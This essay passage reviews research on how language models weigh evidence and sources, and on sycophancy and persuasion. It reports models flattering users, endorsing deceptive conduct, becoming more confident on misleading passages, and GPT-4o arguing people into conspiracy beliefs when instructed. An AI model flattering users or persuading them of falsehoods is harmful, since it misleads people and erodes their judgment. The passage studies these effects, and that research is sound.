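Good evidence raised GPT-4o's confidence, as it should, but an unrelated passage lowered it by six points when it should have had no effect. More worryingly, the model's accuracy rose by 15 points when a passage gave the right answer for a bad reason, so it was evidently taking answers from passages it had little reason to trust. The most extreme result came from GPT-3.5-turbo in arithmetic, where misleading passages raised its stated confidence from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent.

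Some of this behavior may be more rational than it looks. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' confidence in whatever answer they gave, and a model could change its answer after reading a passage. If it has no reason to distrust a misleading passage, switching to the answer the passage supports and becoming more confident could be reasonable. The poor calibration is harder to justify. Without a passage, GPT-4o was 92.5 percent confident on average but right 73 percent of the time. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so these figures are weak evidence about its current models.

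Training can make models better at updating on new evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu, Fei Sha, Kelsey Allen and colleagues had models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. Each choice was evidence of what the user cared about, such as price or the number of stops. Ordinary models learned little after the first round. The researchers then trained models to imitate a program that applied Bayes' rule, including its early guesses, which were often wrong. This worked better than training on the correct answers, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

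This may be because nobody could have worked out the correct answer from the first choice alone. A model that imitates the program's guesses learns how much the evidence supports at each stage. But the method assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences, so a model that had mastered it could still misread Ruth's purchase of a flood barrier.

### When the source changes the argument

Evidence often comes from a named source. Under OpenAI's rule for claims that a system can check, a proof of Pythagoras' theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Political arguments are harder to check. *The Argument and the Letterhead*, a preregistered 2026 study by Loi, tested how models treat the names attached to such arguments.

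Loi used six short texts, one on each side of three issues: AI policy in the United States, Germany's constitutional limit on public debt, and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Five chat models and one specialized evaluator rated how strong each argument was when it was attributed to different organizations. Each rating came from a separate request so that a model couldn't compare the versions, and the study collected 2,976 usable ratings. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and the College Republicans.

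| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of CODEPINK's name on Sol's scores depended on the argument. Scores under the two names differed by 0.28 on one text and by 0.02 in the opposite direction on the other. A fixed prejudice against CODEPINK would have lowered both arguments' scores by the same amount, and if the national-security argument were merely worse, it would have scored badly under both names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects of this kind on some of the German and Swiss texts, while the effects for GPT-4o and the specialized evaluator stayed small.

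Loi's explanation is that a model marks an argument down when it doesn't sound like something the source would say. For example, an anti-war group is unlikely to argue for national security. That is a reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't weaken the argument. If the label is right, the argument may even deserve more trust, just as a defence of John would if it came from the student who had fallen out with him.

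In an earlier and looser set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 treated a mismatch between a politician and an argument as a reason to lower the argument's rating in one case and raise it in another. It rated an argument for keeping the German debt limit at 0.65 with no name attached, but at 0.60 when it was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, because the argument didn't fit her party's usual stance. It rated an argument for reforming the limit at 0.65 with no name, but at 0.75 when it was attributed to a politician known for strict budgets, because his apparent change of mind suggested that the problem was severe. At the end of one conversation, the model wrote that the source of an argument shouldn't matter, and at the end of another that the source was important.

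The main study included no ratings without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered Sol's rating or the College Republicans' name raised it. Loi also didn't vary the groups' apparent expertise separately from their politics, so Sol may have treated CODEPINK as a poor authority on security. The reasons a model writes down may also not be what produced its score.

Still, these models plainly have habits of weighing testimony that nobody set out to give them. If designers avoid choosing between learning people's norms and correcting them, their system will still have whatever norms training happens to produce. Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with two principles and no rule for choosing between them.

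### How much systems flatter

The best-known failure to meet a published standard is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that the update made the model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's own rules discouraged this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This explanation fits the tendency of models trained on approval to agree with users.

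OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that one default couldn't suit them all. That is true of tone, since some people like warmth and others find it tiresome. But it is a weaker explanation for an assistant that agrees with false claims, because Adam and his landlord's insurer need the same estimate. The company also planned to collect more user feedback before releasing a model, which will help if testers check whether the answers are true, but not if they only report whether they liked them.

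In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. If people approved in 40 cases out of 100, for example, a model would approve in 60. The comparison assumes that human advisers are about right, but some may be too harsh.

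Newer models may do better. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Cheng and colleagues, because OpenAI tested whether models give way under pressure, while Cheng and colleagues counted how often models approved of ordinary people's conduct without any special pressure.

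Neither measure distinguishes between the places where a norm can apply, such as the help an assistant gives and the estimates it reports. An assistant that helps Adam write John a warm letter supports Adam's loyalty, while one that tells him John is probably innocent misreports its estimate. A test that counts friendly or approving answers could score the two alike. Training an assistant to lower that score might then remove the warmth along with the falsehood.

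### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

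The experiments recorded people's stated intentions shortly after they read a model's responses or talked to it. They don't show how many friendships suffered, or whether the extra certainty lasted until the next day. But the preference for the flattering model is a problem even if each effect is brief, because people will go back to the model they prefer.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeing one had the opposite effect. One-sided facts made the views more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If that holds more widely, an assistant could give people both sides of the evidence and still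 keep much of what they like about a flattering system.

Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as biased. This makes it hard to find out what standard people want from an assistant by asking them. Someone may sincerely request an impartial adviser and then judge its impartiality by whether it agrees with them. A designer who took the request literally would build a different system from one who followed the ratings.

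### What correction does to people

The best evidence that AI can correct people's beliefs comes from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Each of the 2,190 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Arguing with the model reduced participants' belief in their theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

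Many people still hold the belief after a 20 percent reduction. Someone who began at 80 on a scale of 100 would typically finish at about 64. But many researchers had thought that such beliefs served psychological needs and would hardly respond to evidence, so a reduction this large that lasts two months is impressive.

Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) later replicated the basic result with 955 people. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, which made no significant difference to the result. Most of the effect seems to have come from the facts rather than from any special trust in AI.

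The same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as well as it lowered belief when told to argue against it, and participants liked it better when it argued for the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. This supports a minimum standard of accuracy for what a system asserts, because such a standard hampers someone trying to mislead people much more than someone trying to inform them.

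### Changing a belief and changing a norm

These experiments measured what participants believed, how sure they were and what they intended to do. They didn't measure participants' views on how people should form beliefs, so they can't show whether flattery or correction changes epistemic norms.

The conspiracy experiments may have worked because they didn't try to change those norms. Participants had offered evidence for their theories, which suggests they thought evidence was the right basis for believing them. The model used the same standard to show that their evidence was poor. It would have less success with Adam, because more facts about John wouldn't change his norm. An assistant would have to argue with him about loyalty, and no experiment of this kind has tested that.

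Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking people for the most accurate estimate of John's innocence and for the estimate Adam ought to have, before and after a conversation and again two months later. If the conversation lowered both answers, from 31 and 41 to 26 and 36, it would have changed what people thought about the evidence. If it lowered only the second answer, from 41 to 36, it would have changed how much they thought loyalty should count.

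Flattery from an AI system could change a user's epistemic norms without any argument. A person who hears every day that his reasoning is excellent has little reason to examine it, and may come to think that a good reasoner trusts his first impression. This is still speculation, and single conversations are a poor way to study it because people probably acquire such habits over months.

### Feedback between systems and their users

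Even a small effect on norms could grow if AI systems learn from people who have learned from AI systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this in which models pick up beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users, who become surer of them and write more text expressing them. Later models then train on that text. Over time, views could become less varied, and false ones could become very hard to dislodge.

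Confidence can grow without new evidence. Suppose the people in Ruth's town are each 50 percent sure that one ought to assume the worst about floods. A persuasive article doubles the odds in favour of the rule, so they are now 67 percent sure of it. An assistant trained on what they write agrees with them. If they treat its agreement as independent evidence as strong as the article, they become 80 percent sure. The next assistant learns from their more confident writing, and its agreement takes them to 89 percent. They have learned nothing new since the article and are counting the same evidence repeatedly, much as Ruth's double caution counts the same flood twice.

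The townspeople's mistake is to treat the assistant as an independent source. They could discount its answer if they knew how much of it came from them. That is hard in practice, because the answer also draws on a lot of text they didn't write, and the assistant can't easily identify which parts came from them.

Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis with simulations and with records of real conversations between people and GPT models. In the records, users' topics suddenly became less diverse after new versions came out, and stayed that way. This fits the hypothesis, but the new versions could also have narrowed the range of topics by attracting different users or encouraging people to use them for different tasks. Less diversity isn't always bad. If everyone in the town came to accept an accurate flood map, their views would become more alike and also more accurate.

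If an assistant and its users talk each other into expecting a flood every other year, a few decades without floods will prove them wrong. Norms have no such check, so they could lock in less noticeably than factual beliefs do, although Qiu and colleagues' records don't show that this has happened.

An assistant's influence on its users' norms would also undermine the obvious way to check whether it had learned those norms. Designers might survey users in ten years' time and find that most of them agree with the system about Adam and John. They could take this as proof that the system had learned people's norms, when the users had picked up their norms from the system. To tell the difference, the designers would need answers from before people began using such assistants, or from people who still don't. Psychologists' surveys about newlyweds, friends and feared epidemics, carried out up to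 about 2020, are among the last that chatbots could not have influenced.
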